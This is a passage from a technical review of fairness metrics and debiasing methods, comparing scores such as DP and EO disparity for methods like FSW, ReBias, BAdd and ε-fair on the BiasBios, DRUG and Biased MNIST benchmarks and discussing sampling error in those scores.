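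### Why DP disparity barely moves on BiasBios

On BiasBios, Park, Kim and Whang report a DP disparity of 0.021 for plain training on all the data and between 0.022 and 0.023 for iCaRL, FSW and three other methods. FSW scores 0.022 with or without its weighting. The only methods outside this range are fine-tuning (0.028) and FaIRL (0.015), also the only ones with accuracy below 50%.

The score hardly moves because most of it comes from the data, where women and men hold occupations at different rates. By the counts from Prost and colleagues, about 9.4% of the women in BiasBios are nurses, compared with 0.8% of the men, so even a perfect classifier has a difference of 8.6 points for that occupation. These differences add up, and a classifier can bring DP disparity below their total only by mislabeling people.

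Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi provide a direct estimate of the floor. They add up the differences over all occupations instead of averaging them:

DP sum = Σ |p(y | women) − p(y | men)|

Two debiasing methods trained on all 28 occupations at once were each 99.9% accurate, probably because the text still included the sentence that names the occupation. Their RMS gaps were at most 0.003, but their DP sums were 0.45 and 0.42. Misclassifying one example in a thousand changes the sum by less than 0.005, so the two sums can't both be correct for the same test set. Either one still shows that a nearly perfect classifier has a large DP disparity.

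The floor also limits how accurate a classifier with no DP disparity can be. Half the sum, or about 0.22, is the smallest share of one gender's labels that would have to change for women and men to receive the same mix. Changing the women's labels affects fewer people, because women are 46% of the dataset, but about 10% of all labels would still be wrong (0.46 × 0.22). Such a classifier can therefore be at most about 90% accurate on BiasBios.

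Real classifiers, which already make errors, also lose accuracy when a correction reduces their disparity. When Park, Kim and Whang added the ε-fair correction, iCaRL's disparity score fell from 0.022 to 0.017 and its accuracy from 82.9% to 75.3%. FSW's disparity score fell from 0.022 to 0.016 and its accuracy from 80.9% to 72.3%.

Whether lower DP disparity is worth a loss of accuracy depends on the use. An advertiser who wants women and men to see each job equally often may care about DP disparity, but someone who wants to label biographies correctly has little reason to. For judging debiasing methods on BiasBios, EO disparity is more informative because a perfect classifier scores zero on it. Testers can also balance the test set, as Reddy and colleagues do, so that every occupation has equal numbers of women and men. A perfect classifier then has no DP disparity either.

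### Sums, averages and the number of classes

A DP sum of 0.45 looks about twenty times as large as a DP disparity of 0.022, but most of the difference comes from the formulas. With two groups and the same set of classes,

DP sum = 2K × DP disparity

The example classifier has a DP disparity of 0.305 and a DP sum of 1.22. The sum is 2K times the disparity, or four times here because K is 2. The sum cannot exceed 2, so the disparity cannot exceed 1/K, which is 0.5 with two classes and 0.04 with 25.

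Scores from datasets with different numbers of classes are therefore hard to compare. The highest possible average DP disparity is 0.306 on DRUG, which has two, four and then six classes as the stages go on, and 0.091 on BiasBios, which goes from five classes to 25. FSW scores 0.043 on DRUG and 0.022 on BiasBios, which are 14% and 24% of those maximums. So its lower score on BiasBios doesn't show that it treats women and men more alike there.

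The conversion gives another reason to doubt that Park, Kim and Whang's scores follow their formula. Their BiasBios stages have 15 classes on average, so if the disparity was about 0.022 at every stage, the DP sum would average about 0.66. In the experiments by Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi, iCaRL's sum averaged 0.37 over the stages. Its average accuracy was 99%, so this is close to the sum that the real gender differences between occupations would produce on their own. The stated formula would mean that Park, Kim and Whang's classifiers nearly double those differences. If the code instead recorded the full difference between women and men, the sum would be about 0.33, and the predictions in the two papers would be similar.

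The Biased MNIST scores show the same discrepancy, and both probably have the same cause. FSW's EO disparity of 0.072 on BiasBios would then be a gap of about 7 points rather than 14, which is closer to the 9.1 points that Prost and colleagues found before scrubbing. However, the evidence is indirect, and the EER disparity for fine-tuning does follow its stated formula.

Some papers also reverse the direction of the scale. Reddy and colleagues plot their fairness scores so that higher is better, whereas lower disparity is better in the other papers. Readers should check the direction, formula and number of classes before comparing values.

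### How to report the scores

The accuracy and disparity in one row of a results table should come from the same trained model or the same set of repeated runs. Reddy and colleagues trained about 3,000 models, averaged each configuration over three random seeds, and reported the best value of each score separately, so the accuracy and fairness listed for a method can come from different configurations. They did this to show that bias remained even when each method was judged as generously as possible. It works for that purpose, but readers can't tell from these scores whether any single model was both accurate and fair.

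The most useful thing to publish is the full table of a(y, g), with the number of test examples in each group. For BiasBios that is 56 accuracies, or 50 with the 25 occupations that Park, Kim and Whang use. From this table, a reader can compute every score in this section except DP disparity, which also requires the counts of wrong labels by group. The table would also show whether a published disparity is a gap or half of one, whether an improvement came from many occupations or from one, and whether the worse-off group gained or the better-off group lost. For training in stages, researchers should publish the table after every stage, because an average over stages mixes early results on a few classes with later results on all of them.

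The scores have to come from data the method did not train on, because a penalty can shrink the gaps on the training examples without shrinking them much on other data. On scrubbed biographies, one version of the method in *What's in a Name?* had an RMS gap of 0.05 in training but 0.112 on the test set, where the same network without the penalty had a gap of 0.111.

Many debiasing methods have a setting that controls how much accuracy they give up for fairness, and a single result shows only one value of that setting. A trade-off curve plots accuracy against disparity for many values. *What's in a Name?* plots one for the Adult income data, increasing λ, the strength of its debiasing penalty, from 0 to 10. With no penalty, the accuracy averaged over the two classes was 79.5% and the RMS gender gap was 0.299. At λ = 6, the gap was 0.046 and accuracy had decreased by 7.3%. The gap reached zero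 only when accuracy fell to 50%, which is what a classifier gets by giving everyone the same label.

Curves allow a fairer comparison than single results because a reader can check which method has the lower disparity at the same accuracy. Park, Kim and Whang draw curves for FSW by varying its own λ, which works in the opposite direction, with higher values favouring accuracy. The methods they compare it with have no such setting, so for those they search over other settings and keep the Pareto-optimal results, which no other result beats on both accuracy and disparity. A method tried with more settings has more chances to produce a good result, so a paper should state how many settings it tried for each method and choose among them on validation data.

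## Comparing debiasing methods on the three benchmarks

Debiasing methods differ in the group information they require. On Biased MNIST, a method that receives the colour of every training image can directly identify the rare images whose colour conflicts with the usual colour for their digit, while a method without colour labels must infer which images these are. Scores are therefore easiest to compare between methods that use the same information.

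| Information needed | Examples |
|---|---|
| Each training example's group | Group DRO, BAdd, FSW |
| Each new case's group at the moment of prediction | ε-fair |
| No group labels | ReBias, RUBi, LfF |

Methods without group labels usually rely on some other knowledge. ReBias and RUBi use a second network that can detect only the misleading cue, so the user has to know what sort of cue to expect. A wrong guess can lower accuracy. When Bahng and colleagues tested HEX, a method that removes information about grey-level texture, on their coloured digits, it scored 24.7% on the unbiased test at ρ = 0.99, compared with 89.1% for plain training.

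### ReBias and its early rivals on Biased MNIST

Success on Biased MNIST shows that a method can make a network recognise shapes when colour alone is almost always enough to classify the training images. ReBias attempts this by training two networks together. The main network, f, has filters seven pixels wide. The other network, g, is the colour-only one with one-pixel filters. The main network is trained to minimise

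L(f) + λ × max over g of [D(f, g) − λ_g × L(g)]

where L is a network's classification loss and D measures the statistical dependence between the two networks' internal features. For D, Bahng and colleagues use the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, which is zero only if the features are independent. They set λ and λ_g to 1 and alternate between two updates:

1. They update g to classify digits as well as it can from colour, while making its features depend as strongly as possible on those of f.
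2. They update f to classify digits while making its features depend as little as possible on those of g.

The penalty in the second step works on pairs of images. It pushes f to separate a four and a seven that g treats as alike because they share a background, and to bring together two sevens that g treats as different because their backgrounds differ. In a toy problem with two inputs, one of them misleading, this raised accuracy on unbiased data from 55% to 89%.

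The table gives the accuracies on the unbiased test of Biased MNIST.

| ρ | Plain training | LearnedMixin | RUBi | ReBias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 89.1% | 88.3% | 93.6% | 88.1% |
| 0.995 | 72.1% | 78.2% | 90.4% | 76.0% |
| 0.997 | 33.4% | 50.2% | 43.0% | 64.2% |
| 0.999 | 10.4% | 12.1% | 13.7% | 22.7% |

ReBias leads at the two highest values of ρ, and RUBi leads at the two lowest. ReBias has the better average, 62.7% to RUBi's 60.2%, but a different choice of ρ values could reverse their order.

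At ρ = 0.99, ReBias scores a point below plain training, possibly because its penalty also discourages correct answers. A network that used only shape would make the same prediction as the colour network on about 99% of the training images, because both would usually be right. Its features could not be independent of the colour network's without losing information about the digit. Measuring dependence separately within each digit would avoid this conflict, but Bahng and colleagues did not test whether the conflict explains the result.

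RUBi and LearnedMixin also use the colour network. RUBi uses it to reweight the main network's class scores during training, and LearnedMixin combines the scores of the two networks. At ρ = 0.99, LearnedMixin scored 88.3%, close to plain training, but only 33.6% on the biased test, where the colours match the digits. Its accuracy on conflicting images must therefore have been about 94%, higher than RUBi's 93%. It had apparently learned to avoid the digit that the colour suggests, even when that digit was correct. On real data that resemble the training data, this classifier would do much worse than plain training.

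RUBi's lead did not hold up in the later comparison by Sarridis and colleagues, where it scored 85.9%, 71.8%, 49.6% and 10.6% as ρ rose, below plain training at every value. These early results are now mainly of historical interest because several newer methods score far higher than either RUBi or ReBias.

### Later scores on Biased MNIST

The next table combines results from Sarridis and colleagues with additional ones. The scores for Group DRO, DI and MDN come from *Marginal Debiased Network for Fair Visual Recognition* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024), and those for BISE come from *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026).

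| Method | Colour labels in training | ρ = 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | no | 90.8% | 79.5% | 62.5% | 11.8% |
| ReBias | no | 88.4% | 75.4% | 65.8% | 26.5% |
| LfF | no | 95.1% | 90.3% | 63.7% | 15.3% |
| BISE | no | 95.8% | 92.0% | 90.4% | not given |
| FLAC | no, but uses a cue detector | 97.9% | 96.8% | 95.8% | 89.4% |
| Group DRO | yes | 92.3% | 83.3% | 72.7% | 22.1% |
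| DI | yes | 96.9% | 89.8% | 60.5% | 15.7% |
| EnD | yes | 94.8% | 94.0% | 82.7% | 59.5% |
| MDN | yes | 95.9% | 94.1% | 89.8% | 74.3% |
| FairKL | yes | 97.9% | 97.0% | 96.2% | 90.5% |
| BAdd | yes | 98.1% | 97.3% | 96.3% | 91.7% |

BAdd has the highest score at every ρ. During training, it adds features that represent the colour, b, to the network's own features, h, just before the last layer, which classifies the sum h + b. The colour features are enough to classify the aligned images, so the loss on these images stays near zero and they hardly affect the updates, so the network learns mostly from the conflicting images. After training, Sarridis and colleagues remove b and retrain the last layer on h alone.

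Accuracy depends heavily on implementation details. Placing b alongside h instead of adding it to h lowered accuracy at ρ = 0.999 from 91.7% to 36.5%. Adding colour features after the first layer instead of the fourth lowered accuracy at ρ = 0.99 from 98.1% to 74.6%, which is below plain training.

Methods that use colour labels can still perform poorly. At ρ = 0.999, many mismatched digit-colour pairings have no training images, so Group DRO cannot give them more weight. DI trains a separate classifier for each colour. This works very well at ρ = 0.99, but at 0.999 each colour has only about six conflicting images from which to learn the other nine digits.

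MDN also uses the group labels, but it changes how confidently the network has to classify each group. In training, it subtracts a margin from each class's score, so a conflicting image counts as well classified only if the correct digit outscores the others by more. Wang and colleagues tune the margins on a balanced sample of the training data. They argue that the margins help the network generalise from a few conflicting images, whereas reweighting only makes the same images count for more. At ρ = 0.999, MDN scores 74.3% and Group DRO 22.1%, which is consistent with this argument.

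BISE looks for a less biased subnetwork inside a normally trained network. When it has no colour labels, it trains a second network for one pass through the data and uses that network's predictions instead. These predictions closely match the true colours because the network learns colour before shape. According to *Bias In, Bias Out?*, this makes the unlabelled task close to the labelled one. The same method would be much less useful for a cue that is harder to learn than the task. LfF depends on a similar difference in learning speed, and its accuracy at ρ = 0.997 had a reported spread of 20.3 points.

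On Biased MNIST at ρ = 0.99, the best three methods are within 0.2 points of one another, so this version no longer separates strong methods. Harder versions still do, and *Context-Enriched Contrastive Loss* (2025) extends the range of ρ to 0.9999, which leaves only about six conflicting images in the training set.

Adding a second colour cue also makes the test harder. On FB-Biased-MNIST, where both the background and the digit are coloured, BAdd scored 95.6%, 89.0% and 69.5% at correlation strengths of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99. FairKL, which nearly matched BAdd with one colour cue, scored 42.0% at 0.99. *Multi Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (2025) reports 96.1%, 91.5% and 74.6% for the GMBM method on FB-CMNIST, which appears to be the same dataset. If so, GMBM improves on BAdd by about five points at a correlation strength of 0.99.

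### How FSW chooses what to learn from

FSW addresses a different problem, the uneven forgetting that happens when the gradients of new examples oppose those of some older groups. It gives each new example a weight between 0 and 1, chosen so that the groups' losses should stay low and similar.

From the second stage onwards, Park, Kim and Whang repeat these steps at the start of every pass through the data:

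1. They compute the average loss and average gradient of every group, using stored examples for the old classes and new data for the current ones. They also compute the gradient of each new example.
2. They predict each group's loss after an update, as a function of the weights.
3. They find the weights that minimise the predicted disparity plus λ times the predicted average loss on the new groups.
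4. They train on the new examples with these weights, and on the stored examples as well.

The prediction in the second step is

predicted loss of G = current loss of G − α × g_G · (1/n) Σ wᵢ gᵢ

where g_G is the group's average gradient, gᵢ and wᵢ are the gradient and weight of new example i, n is the number of new examples, and α sets the size of the update. Suppose that g_G is (1, 0) and there are two new examples, with gradients (−1, 1) and (1, 1). With equal weights of 1, their average is (0, 1), its dot product with g_G is zero, and the group's loss should stay the same. If the first example has weight 0, the average becomes (0.5, 0.5) and the loss should fall by 0.5α. If the second has weight 0 instead, the loss should rise by the same amount.

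To reduce EO disparity, the third step minimises

(1/KG) × Σ |predicted loss of (y, g) − predicted loss of y| + λ × average predicted loss on the new groups

with K classes and G values of the sensitive attribute, as before. It uses losses in place of accuracies because small changes in the weights change the losses smoothly. Every predicted loss is a linear function of the weights. Replacing each absolute value with two non-negative variables therefore turns the task into a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly. A more accurate, second-order prediction would make the problem much harder to solve.

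FSW mostly selects examples instead of weighting them. On Biased MNIST, about 11,832 weights per problem were exactly 0 or 1 on average, and only two were in between. A linear program should produce this result because it has a best solution at a corner of the allowed region, where most variables are at one of their limits. On average, about 2,900 new images had a weight above zero, so each pass left out roughly three quarters of the new data.

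FSW uses the disparity only to choose the weights, and the network still trains on classification loss. This may be safer than training the network to minimise the disparity directly. Wang and colleagues tried the direct approach on photographs of faces, adding the loss difference between groups to the ordinary loss. The resulting network had no measured disparity, but its accuracy was 50% on two-class tasks, no better than guessing.

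To save time, Park, Kim and Whang use only the gradients of the network's last layer. A full run of their method on Biased MNIST took about 14 minutes, compared with 16 for iCaRL, 3 for WA and 97 for FaIRL. Using all the layers increased the time for computing gradients from about 4 minutes to more than 6 hours and raised accuracy by only 0.1 points.

### FSW compared with other methods for training in stages

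The methods use different techniques to preserve old knowledge. iCaRL stores representative examples and assigns a new case to the class with the nearest average representation. WA rescales the last layer so that new classes do not dominate old ones. CLAD separates the representations of new classes from those of similar old classes. GSS and OCS use gradients to choose which examples to keep. Only FaIRL and FSW are designed to reduce disparities between groups. Joint training uses all the data at once.

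| Method | Biased MNIST accuracy | EO disparity | DRUG accuracy | EO disparity | BiasBios accuracy | EO disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 94.4% | 0.108 | 44.2% | 0.179 | 82.3% | 0.076 |
| iCaRL | 80.2% | 0.365 | 44.4% | 0.190 | 82.9% | 0.084 |
| WA | 91.6% | 0.140 | 40.8% | 0.134 | 79.6% | 0.076 |
| CLAD | 87.1% | 0.198 | 41.0% | 0.114 | 79.9% | 0.074 |
| GSS | 80.9% | 0.325 | 42.6% | 0.167 | 80.8% | 0.081 |
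| OCS | 82.4% | 0.331 | 40.6% | 0.142 | not run | not run |
| FaIRL | 41.1% | 0.118 | 35.4% | 0.060 | 40.0% | 0.055 |
| FSW | 90.9% | 0.119 | 40.6% | 0.077 | 80.8% | 0.072 |

FSW has the lowest disparity on all three benchmarks among the methods trained in stages, excluding FaIRL, whose accuracy collapsed. FSW is never the most accurate, so Park, Kim and Whang claim only that it has the best trade-off between accuracy and disparity, and the table supports this.

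On Biased MNIST, FSW's main competitor is WA, which is 0.7 points more accurate but has a slightly higher disparity. Most of the other methods do much worse on both scores. The replay buffer may be part of the reason. FSW stores 32 randomly chosen images from each group, so half of the stored images of each old digit are conflicting, compared with 5% of the training set. Replaying them weakens the link between colour and digit, however the new images are weighted. This would help explain why the same training with equal weights scores almost as well as FSW. GSS and OCS, which choose examples by their gradients, sometimes store unequal numbers of images from each group, and their disparities are nearly three times as high.

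iCaRL's high disparity on Biased MNIST probably has another cause. An image's background covers most of its pixels, so the nearest class average may be the one with the same colour, not the same digit. Park, Kim and Whang likewise attribute the disparity to the nearest-average rule. On BiasBios, where a pretrained language model supplies better representations, the same rule may explain why iCaRL is slightly more accurate than joint training.

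DRUG tests whether a method can make recognition rates more equal when the inputs only weakly predict the label. Even joint training is wrong more than half the time. FSW's disparity is less than half that of joint training, but its accuracy is 3.6 points lower. Its disparity is also about a third lower than CLAD's, at almost the same accuracy. This is FSW's largest advantage on the three benchmarks, but it is based on the fewest test cases.

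On BiasBios, a method must reduce the gender gap while still recognising occupations, some of which may have legitimately gendered vocabulary. The methods hardly differ in EO disparity, which is 0.072 for FSW, 0.074 for CLAD and 0.076 for joint training. When Park, Kim and Whang chose FSW's weights to reduce DP disparity instead, EO disparity was 0.069, slightly lower than when they targeted it directly. It is therefore hard to attribute FSW's small improvement to the particular objective it minimises.

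FaIRL is the only adversarial method in the comparison. Park, Kim and Whang attribute its low accuracy to the limited tuning and to the instability of training a classifier and its adversary together. FaIRL performed much better in its creators' experiments, so this result does not show that adversarial training cannot work on BiasBios.

### Why ε-fair raises accuracy on Biased MNIST

ε-fair corrects a finished classifier's predictions to reduce DP disparity, which normally costs some accuracy. The table shows accuracy before and after the correction.

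| Method | Biased MNIST | DRUG | BiasBios |
|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 80.2% → 94.4% | 44.4% → 42.7% | 82.9% → 75.3% |
| WA | 91.6% → 95.3% | 40.8% → 40.4% | 79.6% → 70.8% |
| CLAD | 87.1% → 92.4% | 41.0% → 40.6% | 79.9% → 71.6% |
| GSS | 80.9% → 93.8% | 39.2% → 38.2% | 80.8% → 71.7% |
| OCS | 82.4% → 95.2% | 39.3% → 38.4% | not run |
| FSW | 90.4% → 90.6% | 40.5% → 40.5% | 80.9% → 72.3% |

Some starting accuracies differ from those in the previous table, probably because Park, Kim and Whang chose settings separately for DP disparity.

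Accuracy rises for every method on Biased MNIST and for none on the other two benchmarks. The groups in Biased MNIST leak the label, which could explain this difference, since gender in DRUG and BiasBios adds little information about the label beyond what the inputs already contain. WA and OCS become more accurate than joint training, which did not have the group labels at prediction time.

Other results fit this explanation less well. FSW's correction also had access to the group labels, yet its accuracy rose by only 0.2 points. OCS gained 12.8 points, although its DP disparity fell only from 0.035 to 0.032, so its gain seems to have little to do with making the groups' predictions more alike.

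Some of iCaRL's 14-point gain could also come from a change of classifier. iCaRL normally picks the class with the nearest average, but a correction like ε-fair needs a score for every class, so adding it may have required a different way of producing predictions. This cannot explain the gains of WA, CLAD, GSS and OCS, which already used an ordinary output layer.

Park, Kim and Whang do not give a cause in the main text or the appendix with the full results. Two experiments would help find one. Randomly shuffling the group labels before applying the correction would show whether the gain depends on them. Running iCaRL with an ordinary output layer and no correction would show how much of the gain comes from the classifier.

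DRUG gives clearer evidence that ε-fair can reduce group disparity. It reduced iCaRL's DP disparity from 0.093 to 0.026 while lowering accuracy by 1.7 points, and FSW's from 0.043 to 0.021 with no loss of accuracy. On BiasBios, the correction lowered every method's accuracy by between 7 and 10 points.

### Removing gender and rebalancing BiasBios

A direct test of debiasing methods on biographies is to train them on data in which gender determines the occupation. Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis (2023), in *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*, did this with the *medical-bios* subset. They made two altered versions of its 8,000 training biographies:

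- In the biased version, all psychologists and nurses are women, and all surgeons, dentists and physicians are men. By the published counts, this leaves 5,600 biographies.
- In the balanced version, each occupation has equal numbers of women and men. This leaves about 4,700 biographies, including only 152 nurses of each gender.

RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, was then trained with several debiasing methods. Neutralisation replaces names, pronouns and titles with gender-neutral ones in both training and testing. Group DRO uses gender labels in training. Spectral decoupling and debiased focal loss, which need no gender labels, penalise overconfident predictions, on the theory that very easy predictions often rely on spurious cues.

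The scores are F1 scores, which combine the share of people in an occupation whom the classifier labels correctly with the share of its predictions for that occupation that are correct. The scores for men and women are averages over the five occupations.

| Training data | Method | Men | Women | Male nurses | Female surgeons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | Plain training | 45.9 | 34.6 | 0.0 | 14.8 |
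| Biased | Neutralisation | 81.7 | 82.1 | 61.5 | 69.1 |
| Biased | Group DRO | 53.5 | 60.6 | 0.0 | 48.5 |
| Biased | Spectral decoupling | 48.7 | 50.5 | 0.0 | 38.7 |
| Biased | Debiased focal loss | 45.7 | 47.5 | 0.0 | 14.8 |
| Balanced | Plain training | 83.6 | 84.4 | 76.9 | 73.9 |
| Balanced | Neutralisation | 84.8 | 84.2 | 74.1 | 73.5 |
| Balanced | Group DRO | 84.8 | 85.0 | 74.1 | 79.2 |
| Balanced | Spectral decoupling | 83.5 | 86.2 | 71.4 | 80.0 |
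| Balanced | Debiased focal loss | 82.6 | 85.8 | 74.1 | 76.6 |

On the biased data, neutralisation was the only method that recognised any male nurses. Group DRO could not give male nurses more weight because the training data contained none, the same limitation it has on Biased MNIST at ρ = 0.999. The two penalties on confidence also failed, probably because no training example made medical vocabulary a better predictor than gender. Brandl and colleagues found that every method except neutralisation still relied heavily on words such as "she" and "he".

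The averages by gender hide some of these failures. Spectral decoupling reduced the difference between men and women from 11.3 points to 1.8, although it recognised no male nurses. It did badly on men in some occupations and on women in others, so the errors largely cancelled out. A mean absolute TPR gap would avoid this cancellation.

Neutralisation looks less promising on the original training data. Brandl and colleagues also tested oversampling on this data, repeating biographies from the rarer gender in each occupation until the numbers were equal. The last column shows how accurately a separate classifier could predict gender from the trained model's representations of other biographies.

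| Method | Men | Women | Difference | Gender predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 85.5 | 87.5 | 2.0 | 93.2% |
| Oversampling | 83.8 | 87.5 | 3.7 | 96.6% |
| Neutralisation | 82.5 | 86.8 | 4.2 | 65.4% |
| Group DRO | 84.2 | 86.4 | 2.2 | 98.2% |
| Spectral decoupling | 85.6 | 86.6 | 1.0 | 96.0% |
| Debiased focal loss | 84.5 | 86.4 | 1.9 | 96.2% |

Neutralisation removed far more information about gender than any other method, but it had the largest performance difference between men and women. Spectral decoupling had the smallest difference, even though its representations revealed gender in 96% of cases. The differences are only a few points, and the test set of 1,000 biographies probably contains about 19 male nurses and 24 female surgeons, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain. Still, the results do not support the idea that hiding gender is enough to equalise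 performance.

Some methods remove gender from the representations themselves. The best-known example on BiasBios is iterative nullspace projection, from *Null It Out*. It trains a linear classifier to predict gender, removes the direction that the classifier uses, and repeats this until a linear classifier can no longer do better than guessing. That result shows that the projection worked as designed, but only recognition rates by occupation and gender can show whether it also helped female surgeons or male nurses.

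Under plain training, rebalancing by discarding data reduced the difference between men and women from 2.0 points to 0.8, but it did so by lowering the score for both groups, by 1.9 points for men and 3.1 for women. Brandl and colleagues attribute most of the overall drop to the smaller training set. Oversampling keeps all the data but adds no new information about rare groups such as male nurses, and here it increased the difference.

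Scrubbing is a useful point of comparison for the full set of 28 occupations. Prost and colleagues found that it reduced the average gap by about two points and lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. Because scrubbing needs no gender labels, a method that uses them should improve on this trade-off to justify the extra information.

### Language models that classify without training

A large language model can predict an occupation from a biography without training on labelled biographies. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) tests this with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model Meta released in 2024. The experiment measures how often the model recognises each occupation when the person has a typically masculine or feminine first name, then correlates that occupation's recognition rate with how feminine the name is.

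The language model recognised pastors more often when they had masculine names and dietitians more often when they had feminine names. Both occupations are in BiasBios, and De-Arteaga and colleagues found a similar pattern in classifiers trained on it. The language model had not learned the pattern from a labelled training set, so it must have learned it in earlier training. Names also affected the probabilities the model gave to the two occupations, which partly explains the difference in recognition rates.

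These correlations measure how consistently recognition changes with the name, but not how large the change is, so they are not comparable with the TPR gaps of trained classifiers. Llama-3.1-8B is also far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so the result is weak evidence about them.

Most of the methods above do not apply to a model used in this way, because there is no training set to reweight or rebalance. Users can still scrub or neutralise the biographies, or correct the predictions afterwards. A tester could measure the effect by giving the model each biography twice, once with a masculine name and pronouns and once with feminine ones, and reporting the TPR gap for all 28 occupations. Since the rest of the text would be identical, any consistent difference would come from the name and pronouns.

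Testers who use BiasBios should check whether the model saw the biographies in training. The biographies come from Common Crawl, a common source of training text for language models, and the original web pages include the first sentence, which names the occupation. A model that has memorized a page could give the right occupation regardless of the name and pronouns, which would make its gender gap look smaller than it would be on biographies it hasn't seen.

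## Checking whether a difference between methods is real

On DRUG, FSW has an EO disparity of 0.077, compared with 0.114 for CLAD. FSW may treat women and men more equally, but the difference could also come from the choice of test cases, chance in training, a poor implementation of CLAD or a better search for FSW's settings. Simple arithmetic is enough to check some of these explanations, but others require thousands of training runs.

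### How much disparity chance produces on DRUG

A classifier that is equally accurate for women and men will rarely have a measured EO disparity of exactly zero, because every test set is limited in size. Suppose it recognises a share p of each gender in some class, and the test set has n_w women and n_m men from that class. The measured gap then has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) × (1/n_w + 1/n_m))

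A 30% test set from DRUG has about 566 people, or about 47 in each of the 12 combinations of class and gender. If accuracy p is 0.4, close to what Park, Kim and Whang report for most methods, the accuracy gap between genders within a class has a standard error of √(0.24 × 2/47), or 10.1 percentage points. The average absolute error is about 0.8 times the standard error, so chance produces an average gap of 8.1 points when the true gap is zero. EO disparity is half the average gap, or about 0.040.

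Allowing for unequal class sizes raises the estimate to between 0.042 and 0.044. It would be lower for a classifier that recognised some classes almost always and others almost never. FSW's accuracy on each class differs from its overall accuracy by only 7.7 points on average, so the estimate should be about right for FSW.

Chance does not simply add 0.04 to the true disparity, because it matters less when the true gaps are large. If the true gaps vary around zero from class to class, a rough correction is

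true disparity ≈ √(measured² − chance²)

The table applies it to four methods. The last column covers the case where the code recorded the full gap instead of half of it, as the Biased MNIST scores suggest. Chance alone would then produce about 0.081.

| Method | Reported EO disparity | Corrected, if the score is half the gap | Corrected, if it is the full gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.179 | 0.174 | 0.160 |
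| CLAD | 0.114 | 0.107 | 0.081 |
| FSW | 0.077 | 0.066 | no detectable gap |
| FaIRL | 0.060 | 0.044 | no detectable gap |

If the scores are full gaps, FSW and FaIRL are both at the level expected by chance, and the DRUG results don't justify ranking one above the other. If they are half gaps, both methods probably have some real disparity, but the difference of 0.017 between them is still small. Scores would vary by chance across test sets with a standard deviation of about 0.012 if all six classes counted equally. For an average over the three stages, it could be as high as 0.015, because the two classes introduced first account for 61% of the weight. Some of this error would cancel if both methods were tested on the same people.

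### Why five seeds may not be enough

Retraining a model with different random seeds, which fix the random choices made in training, and averaging the results does not remove the disparity due to chance. EO disparity uses absolute values, so gaps in favour of women do not cancel gaps in favour of men, and the average over many runs would stay near 0.04.

Park, Kim and Whang train each model with five seeds and report the standard deviation of the scores, but they do not state whether each seed also draws a new test set. If the test set stays the same, all five models are tested on the same 566 people. The roughly 21 women in the "last month" class might be unusually hard to classify, which would affect every run without increasing the standard deviation. If each seed draws a new test set, any two of the sets share about 30% of their people, so the five runs are not fully independent.

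The standard deviation across five runs is 0.010 for FSW and 0.005 for the same training with equal weights. Both are below the 0.012 to 0.015 expected from redrawing the test set. This is weak evidence that the test set stayed the same, because five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation and some other methods have much larger ones.

FSW's lead over CLAD is uncertain even if we go by the reported standard deviations. CLAD's is 0.043, so the 0.037 difference between their averages has a standard error of about 0.020. FSW's lead over iCaRL, which scores 0.190, is much too large for variation between runs to explain.

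Anyone who has saved the predictions can check for sampling error without training anything:

- To find the level due to chance, shuffle the gender labels among people in the same class, recompute EO disparity, and repeat this a few thousand times. If the real score falls within the usual range of the shuffled ones, the test has not detected a gender gap.
- To compare two methods, draw 566 people from the test set with replacement, score both methods on that sample, and repeat. The spread of the differences shows how much the comparison depends on who is in the test set.

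### Small groups in BiasBios

BiasBios has about 99,000 test biographies, but only about 34 describe female rappers. If a classifier recognises 70% of these, the standard error is 7.9 points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 55% to 85%. With about 318 male rappers in the test set, the gap between the sexes would have to exceed about 16 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. For professors, at the same recognition rate, a gap of about one point would be enough.

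Reducing the standard error for female rappers to 2.5 points would require testing on about 340 of them, but the whole dataset has only 136. A tester could still halve the standard error by using cross-validation to test on all 136. This would involve dividing the dataset into four parts and testing on each part in turn after training on the other three.

Testing each occupation separately is also likely to produce some false alarms. Even if a classifier had no true gaps, one or two of the 28 occupations would probably still have a gap beyond the usual 95% limit.

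Small groups affect the summary scores too, because every occupation counts equally. An error of 10 points in the gap for rappers can change EO disparity over all 28 occupations by 0.0018, nearly as much as the difference of 0.002 between FSW and CLAD. Park, Kim and Whang leave rappers out, and their averaging over stages gives small occupations less influence. The five largest occupations, which come first, have 46% of the weight, while DJs count only in the last stage. This makes the average less noisy, but also a poor measure of performance on the groups with the fewest training examples.

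### What FSW's weighting adds

An ablation removes one part of a method to measure what that part contributes. In one ablation, Park, Kim and Whang compared FSW with a version of their system that gives all new examples equal weight. They also replaced CPLEX, the solver for FSW's linear programs, with HiGHS. Both solvers handle the same problem, so the change should have almost no effect on fairness, and it gives a rough idea of how much the scores vary for unimportant reasons.

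| Version | Biased MNIST, EO disparity | DRUG, EO disparity | BiasBios, EO disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.126 ± 0.005 | 0.080 ± 0.005 | 0.073 ± 0.002 |
| FSW | 0.119 ± 0.007 | 0.077 ± 0.010 | 0.072 ± 0.001 |
| FSW with the other solver | 0.117 ± 0.006 | 0.077 ± 0.010 | 0.070 ± 0.002 |

On Biased MNIST, the weighting lowered EO disparity by 0.007, with a standard error of about 0.004. The 95% confidence interval runs from an increase of 0.002 to a decrease of 0.016, so the true effect could be zero. Even if the effect is real, it is only about 6% of the disparity. On BiasBios, changing the solver had a larger effect than the weighting.

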